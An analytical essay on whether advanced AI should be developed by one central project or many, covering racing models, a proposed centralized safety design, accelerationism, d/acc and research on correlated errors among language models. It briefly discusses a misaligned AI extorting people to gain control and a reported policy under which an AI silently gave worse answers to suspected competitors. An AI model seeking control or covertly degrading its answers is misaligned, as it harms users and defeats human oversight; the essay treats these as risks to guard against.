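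Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually reduces risk. They also recommend building trust and sharing discoveries, which lower the enmity between teams (e) without changing the number of teams (n). In the no-information case, only the product en matters, so merging five companies with an enmity of 0.4 into two national projects with an enmity of 1 would not reduce the risk.

The model leaves out regulation. If a regulator could enforce total safety (s = 1) on every team, the danger would disappear even with all the teams still racing. The model also assumes any team can choose total safety, when perhaps nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI safe. The result is best read as a warning about incentives, and the percentages as illustrations of how those incentives work.

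### More draws from the urn

More projects could mean more danger even if nobody raced, because each attempt to build AGI could produce a system with the wrong goals. This is a serious reply to Forethought's tentative preference for several projects. If one bad system can do more harm than a good one can prevent, the sensible policy is to make few attempts, inspect each system closely, and use the good ones for safety research before trying again.

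The argument that many independent developers are more dangerous depends on attack being easier than defence. People are easy to kill and threaten, and a hostile AI might gain control by extorting only a few of them. If a careful project builds a safe AI and a careless one builds a dangerous AI three months later, the safe AI may not help much unless its owner uses the lead to stop everyone else, which is a form of central control.

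The same arithmetic applies to theft. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the model if there is a single project. With three projects, they might put less effort into each and have only a 33% chance of stealing each model. They would still have about a 70% chance of stealing at least one.

But one good project may also improve the others. A project that finds a reliable way to give AI the right goals could share it, and one that demonstrates a serious danger could persuade regulators and rivals to change course. As long as a bad system can do only limited damage, five projects of which two have solved the problem may well be safer than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The argument for fewer projects becomes much stronger once a single system could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

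In this argument, the danger depends on the number of draws, meaning new models trained, rather than the number of developers. A central project that pooled everyone's chips and trained ten new models in quick succession would make more draws than five companies that trained one each, so central control reduces the danger only if the controller is willing to go slowly.

### What a careful central project would look like

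The best designs for a central project try to make it go slowly when necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should create one, and proposes seven features in case it does:

1. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings and formal dissent have their own channels.
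2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. Keeping it halted takes increasingly senior approval.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or forbids large training runs and internal uses of new models.
4. One team audits the project's safety work, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises, including theft of a model and a power grab inside the project.
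6. A group outside the core project develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
7. The board limits how far AI may take over the project's own research.

The power to halt is a unilateral veto, like the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. Someone might use it by mistake, but that might waste an hour, whereas a mistaken decision to continue might be irreversible. Staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and win a supermajority of the board before resuming work or passing any of several other checkpoints.

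A central project could apply one set of limits without worrying that a domestic rival would ignore them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. But nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a central project would probably have to pause. A government that had founded it to beat a foreign rival would be under heavy pressure to keep going.

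The proposal does not cover the wider danger of power concentration. The board judges technical safety, while officials decide what the AI is for, so a model could pass every checkpoint and then faithfully help a president stage a coup.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes including other countries to reduce that danger. Haydn Belfield compares private projects, a US national project, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. He ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He ranks a national project last on resistance to misuse, below even private companies. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unresolved debate.

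The allies would contribute money, energy, researchers and, most importantly, the supply chain for chips, which runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Governments would first agree on a pilot, order the next generation of chips in advance, and expand the project only if the pilot succeeded. Because several parliaments and many investors would have to agree, Belfield expects more public debate than there was over the Manhattan Project, whose spending the US government hid from Congress and the vice president. A rival state might also fear a surprise attack less, since having so many partners would make one hard to plan secretly.

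Belfield expects the US government to have the final say in the partnership, which is its weak point. The allies would be entitled to consultation and free to withdraw, but the computing clusters would be on American soil under American security. An ally that left could withhold future chips or money, but it could not take back the models or the machines already there. East Asian allies also depend on the United States for their defence, as he acknowledges, so their threat to leave may not be very credible. The partnership would be better than a secret national project, but the checks on it would be weakest once it had built the most powerful AI.

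### A break-even calculation

If each of n developers has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, whether by accident or by abuse, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this is 4.9% with five developers and 18.2% with twenty.

A careful authority that replaced them might have a 0.5% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident and a chance q of catastrophic abuse. Its total risk would be 1 − 0.995 × (1 − q), which is lower than the five developers' risk only if q is below about 4.4%. The numbers are invented, but the limit on q shows how trustworthy the authority would have to be.

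| Developers | Yearly risk from each | Combined risk | Authority is safer if its yearly chance of abuse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | about 0% |

If binding rules cut each developer's risk from 1% to 0.2%, the limit for five developers falls from 4.4% to about 0.5%. At 0.1% each, five developers are as safe as an authority that never abuses its power. A supporter of central control could fairly object that rules this effective would also make the authority more careful. If the authority's accident risk also falls to 0.2%, the limit rises only modestly, from about 0.5% to about 0.8%.

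The formula assumes that developers fail independently. If all five rely on the same flawed method, they may fail in the same year for the same reason. If their failures overlap completely, the combined risk at p = 1% is 1% instead of 4.9%, and the authority's limit falls to about 0.5%. Shared flaws make developers less useful as checks on one another, but they also weaken the argument that more developers mean more chances of failure. Racing strengthens that argument because it raises each developer's risk, p, as the number of developers, n, grows.

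The example also includes other developers only as sources of danger. AI helps defenders too, and a second capable developer might find a vulnerability before an attacker does or help contain the damage. That would reduce the harm from each failure, perhaps by a lot for cyberattacks and much less for a weapon that has no defence.

Finally, the calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If an irreversible abuse of power is ten times as bad as an accident from which society recovers, the authority's 4.4% limit falls to about 0.44%. But if the accident would kill everyone and the abusive regime might one day fall, the accident would be worse, and a supporter of central control could reasonably accept a much higher risk of tyranny.

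## How protected plurality differs from unrestricted acceleration

Supporters of protected plurality and of unrestricted acceleration both answer the case for central control by arguing that other developers can protect people as well as endanger them. They disagree about how to get and keep many independent sources of advanced AI. Supporters of protected plurality think somebody has to maintain the conditions in which rivals survive and defenders keep up with attackers, whether through law, public money or a deliberate choice of what to build. Accelerationists expect fast competition to maintain most of these conditions without such help.

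### How several sources might protect people

The simplest protection is the ability to leave. Liberman and Liberman (2026), brothers who built a computing network called Gonka, argue that an open network can limit what the largest cloud companies demand by making them optional, even if it doesn't outperform them. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 a month to a user, while a rival's service is worth $70 and costs $20. The rival would leave the user $50 better off than having no service, so the dominant supplier can charge at most $50 and still keep the user. With no rival, it could charge up to $100. If switching would mean losing data and habits worth $15 a month to the user, the limit rises to $65. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of bad treatment, such as intrusive surveillance or arbitrary refusals.

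The rival must have enough capacity to serve the people who leave, though, and must not depend on their old supplier. Gonka is for inference, which means running already trained models, so it gives users another place to run a model but does not add another developer. The brothers also stand to gain if their readers accept the argument.

Rivals can also find one another's mistakes. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), argues that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover errors. He accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and understands why others therefore want to restrict access. But he thinks these dangers make it more important that many of the best researchers can study the most capable systems. At present, they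 mostly have to join one of a few secretive companies to do so. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Universities produced much of the research behind these models but can hardly use the best of them.

Aviation supports the case for protected plurality better than the case for unrestricted acceleration. Competition gives aircraft makers a reason to expose their rivals' faults, but also to hide their own. They must therefore report serious incidents, while public investigators examine the wreckage and publish their findings, and regulators can ground an aircraft.

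Konwinski doesn't want "openness at all costs" either. He proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. It would have a smaller budget than the largest laboratories, but he hopes this would push its researchers towards designs, safety techniques and tests that those laboratories overlook. He cites the internet as a precedent. Telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close it, but it stayed open because individuals such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built protocols that anyone could use without permission.

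The commons would be a stronger check on the leaders if it trained its own models, because it would then be an independent source, though a weaker one than the leaders. The leaders could withdraw any models they lent it to study. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, which both benefit from having a choice of models to build on. He also founded an institute that funds open AI research.

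Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and clean-energy investor, contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build a single superintelligence before anyone else does, with a "Plural" one, in which nearly everyone has powerful AI. He argues that the plural world gets its safety from defenders having AI roughly as powerful as attackers have, so nobody's survival depends on the design of one system. Naam expects accidents and malicious use, as with every technology since the printing press. He still puts the burden of proof on those who would centralise AI, because more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments.

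A reader replied to Naam that diversity is not automatically good, and asked him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". This objection is hard to answer where attack is easier than defence. With a new pathogen, for example, the defender's AI may design a vaccine in days, but people will still have to wait for someone to manufacture it. Naam's appeal to history is also weaker than it looks, because if a technology had destroyed our civilisation, we would not be here to record it. His two futures also don't settle how strong the rules on developers should be. Naam does, however, have a less obvious financial stake than most people in this debate.

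The remaining protection concerns information. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expects people to get almost everything they read or look up through AI assistants. If a few companies on the American west coast supplied all the assistants, they would filter what most of the world learns. LeCun wants many assistants with different owners and opinions, as democracies have with the press. Open-weight models make this affordable, because a newspaper, a university or a small country can adapt one to its own language and values without paying for the original training.

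LeCun argues that rules on research and development would destroy this diversity. A developer held responsible for whatever strangers do with its published weights will probably stop publishing them, leaving only the closed companies. He objects much less to rules on finished products. This distinction is useful but hard to apply to open weights, because publishing them both contributes to research and releases something people can use immediately. The comparison with the press may also support regulation more than LeCun intends, because many democracies have limited how many newspapers or broadcasters one owner can hold.

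Meta, then LeCun's employer, gained from the argument. Because Meta gave its models away while its rivals sold access to theirs, open weights drew outside programmers to Meta and undercut those rivals. Rules against open weights would therefore have hurt Meta most. LeCun has since founded a company that pursues a different kind of AI, and such a newcomer would also prefer light rules on research.

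### The claim that speed prevents monopoly

Guillaume Verdon, then writing under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and another pseudonymous founder set out the tenets of effective acceleration, or e/acc, in 2022. They hold that physics favours systems that capture more energy and use it to grow, and that civilisation is such a system. They regard markets and technology as a kind of distributed intelligence that adapts better than any planner could. They conclude that people should speed the process up and trust it to adapt. In *Ep 76* of the podcast *American Optimist*, Lonsdale introduces the movement as a cultural counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements", and it has always been partly a reaction to people who want AI to slow down.

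The physics does not support the policy, because even if energy-hungry systems do tend to spread, that is not a reason to want them to, just as a virus's success is not a reason to help it. Growth by itself is also not a reason to prefer many sources over one. If a monopoly captured energy faster than a competitive market, the tenets would seem to support the monopoly.

Under its tenets, e/acc also has no special loyalty to biological life. Verdon, a founder of e/acc, seems to reassure readers that intelligence without consciousness would be at a disadvantage against conscious kinds, in a passage a commenter quotes under a critical post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Readers of that post disagreed about what the passage meant. One complained that Verdon buries any point under irony and technobabble, while another thought the underlying question was interesting and not clear-cut. Plurality is meant to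 protect people, whereas Verdon may consider a future in which people no longer decide much a success.

*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a crypto-press account of Verdon's 2026 debate with Vitalik Buterin, describes Verdon's view that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or technical design can concentrate it. In his manifesto, Marc Andreessen is similarly confident that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. The reasoning is that when technology moves quickly, this year's best product is soon obsolete, so a leader has little time to exploit its position and newcomers keep getting another chance. On this view, rules slow that turnover, and they cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than a company with a large legal department. Developers who obey the rules may also fall behind less scrupulous competitors.

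These mechanisms are real, but fast obsolescence helps newcomers only if they can afford to train each new generation of models. If each generation costs more to train than the last, fast obsolescence favours whoever has the most money to reinvest. The crypto-press account describes a related pattern with the internet, which spread information widely until a few platforms became its gatekeepers.

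Verdon's side makes a stronger case when it criticises the alternatives. Supporters of decentralised technology often propose to govern AI through blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party controls. But *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* lists several problems with this idea that Verdon and others in e/acc have raised or could raise. Blockchains do not change who owns the chips, which a few companies make and a few others buy in bulk. A vote can take weeks to reach a quorum, and AI changes in that time. Where votes come with tokens, the richest AI companies could buy enough of them to steer the body meant to restrain them. The point about chips also counts against e/acc, since faster AI development does not by itself spread ownership of chips more widely.

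Verdon is the founder and chief executive of Extropic, which is developing a new type of computing hardware for AI. Faster development with fewer rules would enlarge its market. If its chips made AI much cheaper to run and anyone could buy them, they might also spread power as he predicts. a16z crypto, which produced the debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, had its own interests too. Its chief technology officer was one of the hosts, and the notes list a discussion of crypto as a "trust layer" between people and AI. a16z, which Andreessen co-founded, discloses that it invests in crypto tokens and acts in its own financial interest when it does.

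Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, combines the language of plurality with much of the accelerationist programme. Axios' *Zuckerberg* describes the manifesto he published in August 2026 and an interview he gave beforehand. He worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss, and he wants to put the technology "in everybody's hands". He promises free or affordable access for everyone, with an auction to allocate compute among paying users. He also opposes any policy that would delay American model releases, even by a month, because foreign developers might pull ahead.

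Giving everyone access to AI does not create many independent sources of it. If three billion people used Meta's assistant, they would all rely on one supplier that could change it or switch it off. Meta's plan to publish the weights of two models does more for independence. There is also some tension between the manifesto's warning against a world where only some countries have the most powerful AI and its call for policies that keep one country ahead.

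Meta would gain a good deal from all this. Benaich and Parekh do not place it among the frontier companies, and a company that is behind loses less by giving models away than its rivals lose when their customers switch to those models. Meta would collect revenue from the auctions, and its rules already let it train on nearly everything users say to its assistant, except in a recent incognito mode. The manifesto also promises a $1 billion fund for places where Meta owns data centres, which should make those centres easier to build. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, but Zuckerberg's majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board weakens this check.

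The leading laboratories would profit just as clearly from rules that kept followers out. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they help predict which parts of a position will last. Meta, for example, is only now resuming open releases of some models after a pause. An independent source that exists because openness currently suits one company may disappear when that company's strategy changes.

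### Buterin's reply to acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), which introduced defensive acceleration, Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology will make the future far better. But he argues that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not lead to the right direction by itself. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes the idea as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means speeding up defence more than attack.

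His example is a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media have caught two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from public instructions. Buildings already filter their air, so only about 60% of people need to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected. The disease fades within two months, without any authority ordering a lockdown or anyone knowing in advance who might release a virus.

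Buterin explains the combination by removing one part at a time:

- Without the emphasis on defence, the result is a decentralised version of e/acc. It may prevent a dictatorship by the group one happens to fear, but the underlying danger remains.
- Without decentralisation, a central authority decides what is safe. Buterin thinks the centre is often itself a source of risk, and points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.
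- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in places, for example against nuclear proliferation, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

Buterin replies to e/acc that when attack is easier than defence, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, and sooner or later someone offers to protect them. The protector has to be stronger than any attacker, which also makes it stronger than anyone who might later want to remove it. In his words, this leads to someone "permanently establishing themselves at the top". Unrestricted acceleration could therefore lead, without anyone having argued for it, to the central control that its supporters most dislike.

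The reply is partly persuasive, because frightened people often do accept emergency powers. But it depends on telling defensive technology from offensive technology, which is easier for air filters than for AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Research on how a virus escapes a vaccine can help both attackers and defenders. Some tools clearly favor defense, such as a proof that a program has no memory errors, but a policy of building those tools doesn't settle what to do about the rest.

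The other difficulty is that there may be too little time to build these defences. AI safety researchers argued that the world could build them all if very powerful AI were fifty years away, but that if it were perhaps five years away, the world would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism he received. He accepts it enough to support legal liability and, if that proves too weak, an ability to cut the world's computing power for a year or two. This support for restrictions is the clearest difference between d/acc and unrestricted acceleration. As a co-founder of Ethereum, Buterin also benefits if societies adopt the cryptographic tools that d/acc recommends, although the air filters and vaccines it recommends have little to do with his business.

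Buterin has since applied the same objection to the careful companies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander. Alexander opposes the idea that worried staff should quit AI companies and warn the public. He prefers what he calls plan C, in which companies that take safety seriously would race ahead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before careless rivals catch up.

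There is a serious case for this plan, because if the careless companies will not stop, a careful one that drops out only removes itself from the race, and a lead of even a few months might be enough to fix a known fault. Buterin answers that the plan works the same way as an openly domineering one, because in both cases a group that believes itself good accelerates to be in charge. He borrows Alexander's own older distinction between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A technological lead is the second kind, since a company that is wrong about its own goodness can use it just as effectively.

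EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports further doubts from the same essay. Companies might not keep their safety promises under competition, and rivals might not cooperate once one company is ahead. If several companies each followed plan C, each would see the others as the danger, and their caution would produce an arms race. Buterin's alternative combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He claims only medium confidence in any of this. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years and expects no agreement to stop could accept all his objections and still think plan C the least bad choice.

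### Why a lead might keep growing

Whether speed prevents monopoly depends largely on whether followers can keep up. Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they can. Because of economies of scale, an organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead grows. Historically, two things have prevented total dominance: large organisations become clumsy, and knowledge spreads as employees change jobs, competitors take products apart, and poorer countries copy richer ones.

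Buterin thinks large organisations are becoming less limited by the difficulty of coordination and by the spread of their technology to competitors. Automation lets an organisation grow without adding more people to coordinate. A competitor could buy a machine and take it apart, but it cannot do that with software that stays on the seller's servers. Although ideas spread faster than ever, control over the products built from them stays with the seller, because users can neither inspect nor change the service they receive.

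He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a larger ratio. The worst case, he said, is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute, because its discoverer could use it to find the remaining improvements before anyone else.

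A toy model makes the competing forces easier to see. Let R be the leader's capability divided by that of its nearest follower, so that R = 1 means they are level. Each year economies of scale add a share s to R, while imitation closes a share d of the gap, which is R − 1. Then

next year's R = R + sR − d(R − 1).

R stops changing when sR = d(R − 1), and solving for R gives

R = d/(d − s).

If imitation closes 30% of the gap each year, d = 0.30. With s = 0.10, R settles at 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, so the leader stays 50% more capable than its follower. With s = 0.25, R settles at 0.30/0.05 = 6. Economies of scale are 2.5 times as strong in the second case, but the leader's margin over its follower is ten times as large, at 5 instead of 0.5. Once s reaches d, R never settles. At s = 0.30, it rises by 0.30 every year, and at higher values of s it rises faster and faster.

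The numbers are invented, but whatever their values, R moves slowly towards a distant resting point when s is close to d. If R starts at 1.5 and s jumps to 0.25, R is only about 2.5 after five years and 3.3 after ten, although it eventually approaches 6. A modest lead today is therefore weak evidence of where the market is heading. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, which suggests that imitation is still strong but does not show that it will stay ahead of s.

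A sudden leap can matter even when the long-run outcome is harmless. Suppose s = 0.10, d = 0.30, and a discovery raises R from 1.5 to 10. R would eventually return to 1.5, but after five years it would still be about 4.3. If the leader used those years to take over its rivals or have them banned, its lead would never shrink.

### What would make followers faster

In the model, the resting point depends only on the ratio of s to d. Whether acceleration helps or harms plurality therefore depends on which of the two it speeds up more.

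| Effect of acceleration | s | d | R settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Doubles the leader's gains only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Doubles both | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Doubles the leader's gains, helps imitators more | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Triples the leader's gains only | 0.30 | 0.30 | No limit |

Verdon in effect claims that open competition leads to the outcome in the fourth row, or at least the third. Buterin fears the second or the fifth. AI that does research is the best example of how the same technology could lead to either the outcomes Verdon predicts or the ones Buterin fears. If a company sells its best research model to everyone, followers can use it to catch up, so d rises along with s, but if the company keeps the model for its own staff, only s rises.

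Several other things would raise d. Developers could publish weights and methods. Computing hardware could get cheaper for everyone faster than the leader's budget grows. Engineers could be free to take their skills to a competitor, and customers to take their data. Public money could pay for a commons like Konwinski's, whose researchers would publish what they learned.

A leader has little reason to want any of this, because its profits depend on keeping d low. Konwinski cites a 2026 policy under which Anthropic's AI could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Followers have the opposite incentive, which is one reason Meta publishes weights, but a follower that catches up acquires the leader's incentives. An accelerationist can reply that there will always be another follower, but that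 is true only if d stays above s long enough for one to survive, and nothing in the model suggests that competition will guarantee this.

Rules can raise or lower d. Requiring large providers to let customers move their data and tools would raise it, as would the compulsory sales to rivals that Forethought suggests. A licence that only the leader could afford would lower it. Protected plurality therefore needs particular rules, and an accelerationist's example of a rule that entrenched an incumbent does not show that every rule does.

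The formula leaves out one risk of imitation: whatever lets followers copy useful abilities quickly will usually let them copy dangerous ones too. A high d therefore brings back the problem of the least careful developer. Buterin proposes spreading defensive abilities first, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Copying can also cause correlated errors, because a follower that trains on the leader's answers may inherit many of the leader's mistakes.

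## Experiments on whether different AI models are really independent

AI models from different sources can correct one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on the same benchmark questions and found a large overlap. How much this matters depends on why a second source is needed. A customer cut off by one supplier can still use a rival's model, even if it makes the same errors in mathematics.

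### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three sets of answers. The largest came from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face and covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second came from the Stanford leaderboard HELM and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

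For each pair of models on the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time on average, when random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On Hugging Face it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as expected. More worryingly, accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

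Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who have never met can fall for the same trick question. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. But the overlap directly affects auditing. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, weaker models got marks that were too high because the judge accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

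Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so a confident choice counts differently from a near-guess.

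Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The trend comes from comparing models available by early 2025, so it does not prove that each new generation will be more alike than the last.

### What ten models are worth

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlated opinions are worth. Suppose the errors of n models all have the same variance, σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the models' average error is then

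σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For N independent models it would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes that are either right or wrong. Ten models with ρ = 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent ones, and ten with ρ = 0.2 count as about 3.6. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.6 even a thousand models count as fewer than 1.7.

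Kim and colleagues' 60% should not be used as ρ in this formula. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, while ρ measures whether they fail on the same questions. Two models could fail independently (ρ = 0) and still choose the same wrong answer whenever both fail, or fail on exactly the same questions (ρ = 1) and never choose the same wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven American, Chinese and French companies judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each of three datasets supplied 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and a model's answer counted as an error if most of them disagreed with it. On the main dataset ρ averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. If their errors had been independent, a majority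 vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, practically the same as the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the best models from all seven companies together counted as only 1.9 independent models. Panels of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people on the same datasets, but this comparison favors people because the answer key was their own majority view, so a mistake that most of them shared was not counted as an error.

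Other 2026 studies found average correlations between about 0.25 and 0.77, depending on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) made the widest comparison, with up to 67 models from 21 providers.

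| Source | Task | Models | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen | Mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Chen | Programming | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| Chen | Multiple-choice science | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 15 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
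| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Classifying software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |

The effective numbers for Chen's tasks, forecasting and estimation come from putting the published correlations into the formula. The correlation for the software task is calculated backwards from its effective number. The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people, but takes that range from earlier research rather than from people's answers to the same questions.

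An average correlation also doesn't show how often every model fails at once. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated, all three might fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as often as a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, every model failed on ten. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a large group of models look safer than it is, because some model will usually guess right. These counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

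The same data also give the best evidence that extra sources help. The most accurate model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, but 94.8% were solved by at least one of the 67 models. The extra models help anyone who can check an answer, because only one model needs to be right. Without a way to check, a user has to decide which model to believe, which is much harder. Chen tried four automatic methods of predicting from the question which of 15 models to trust, and none reliably did better than always using the best model. Combining different models did help when they were about equally good. In one test, combining answers from three such models gave results 2.7 percentage points better, on average, than combining three answers from the best model alone.

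### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions have no correct answer, and the concern with these is that all the assistants will say much the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. These similarity figures do not belong in the formula for N either. Some models used identical phrases when describing an imaginary range of phone cases.

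In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some evidence of convergence, but neither group compared the models with people answering the same requests.

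The dispute extends to the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". With 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of 750 answers, followed by a long list of rarer comparisons. That is arguably more uniform than two groups, but the models were already producing some rarer ideas, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This only partly supports LeCun's hope that many assistants would give people many views, because users can get variety if they ask for it, but most will probably take the first answer.

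### Models from different countries

In Jiang and colleagues' data, American and Chinese models hardly differed more from each other than two American models did. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.82 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Kohli's panel, one of the three most similar pairs was a French model and a Chinese one. Nobody has established why, though developers may use overlapping data or train on one another's outputs.

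Values show a similar pattern. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two standard questionnaires on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, changed this only slightly.

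Models from different countries differ more in what they refuse to do. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models refused political requests more often when the activity could help people coordinate. The increase was 27.1 percentage points for Chinese models and 14.5 for American ones. Chinese models were also especially sensitive to requests about China. American models refused these requests more often than requests about a foreign or fictional place too, but the effect was weaker. An American model may well help someone whom a Chinese model refuses, so having sources in several countries seems to protect people better against political restrictions than against ordinary mistakes.

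### One accurate tool against several weaker ones

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a group can be worse off when everyone in it uses the most accurate algorithm available, even if that algorithm never breaks down. "Monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, like farmers who all plant one crop.

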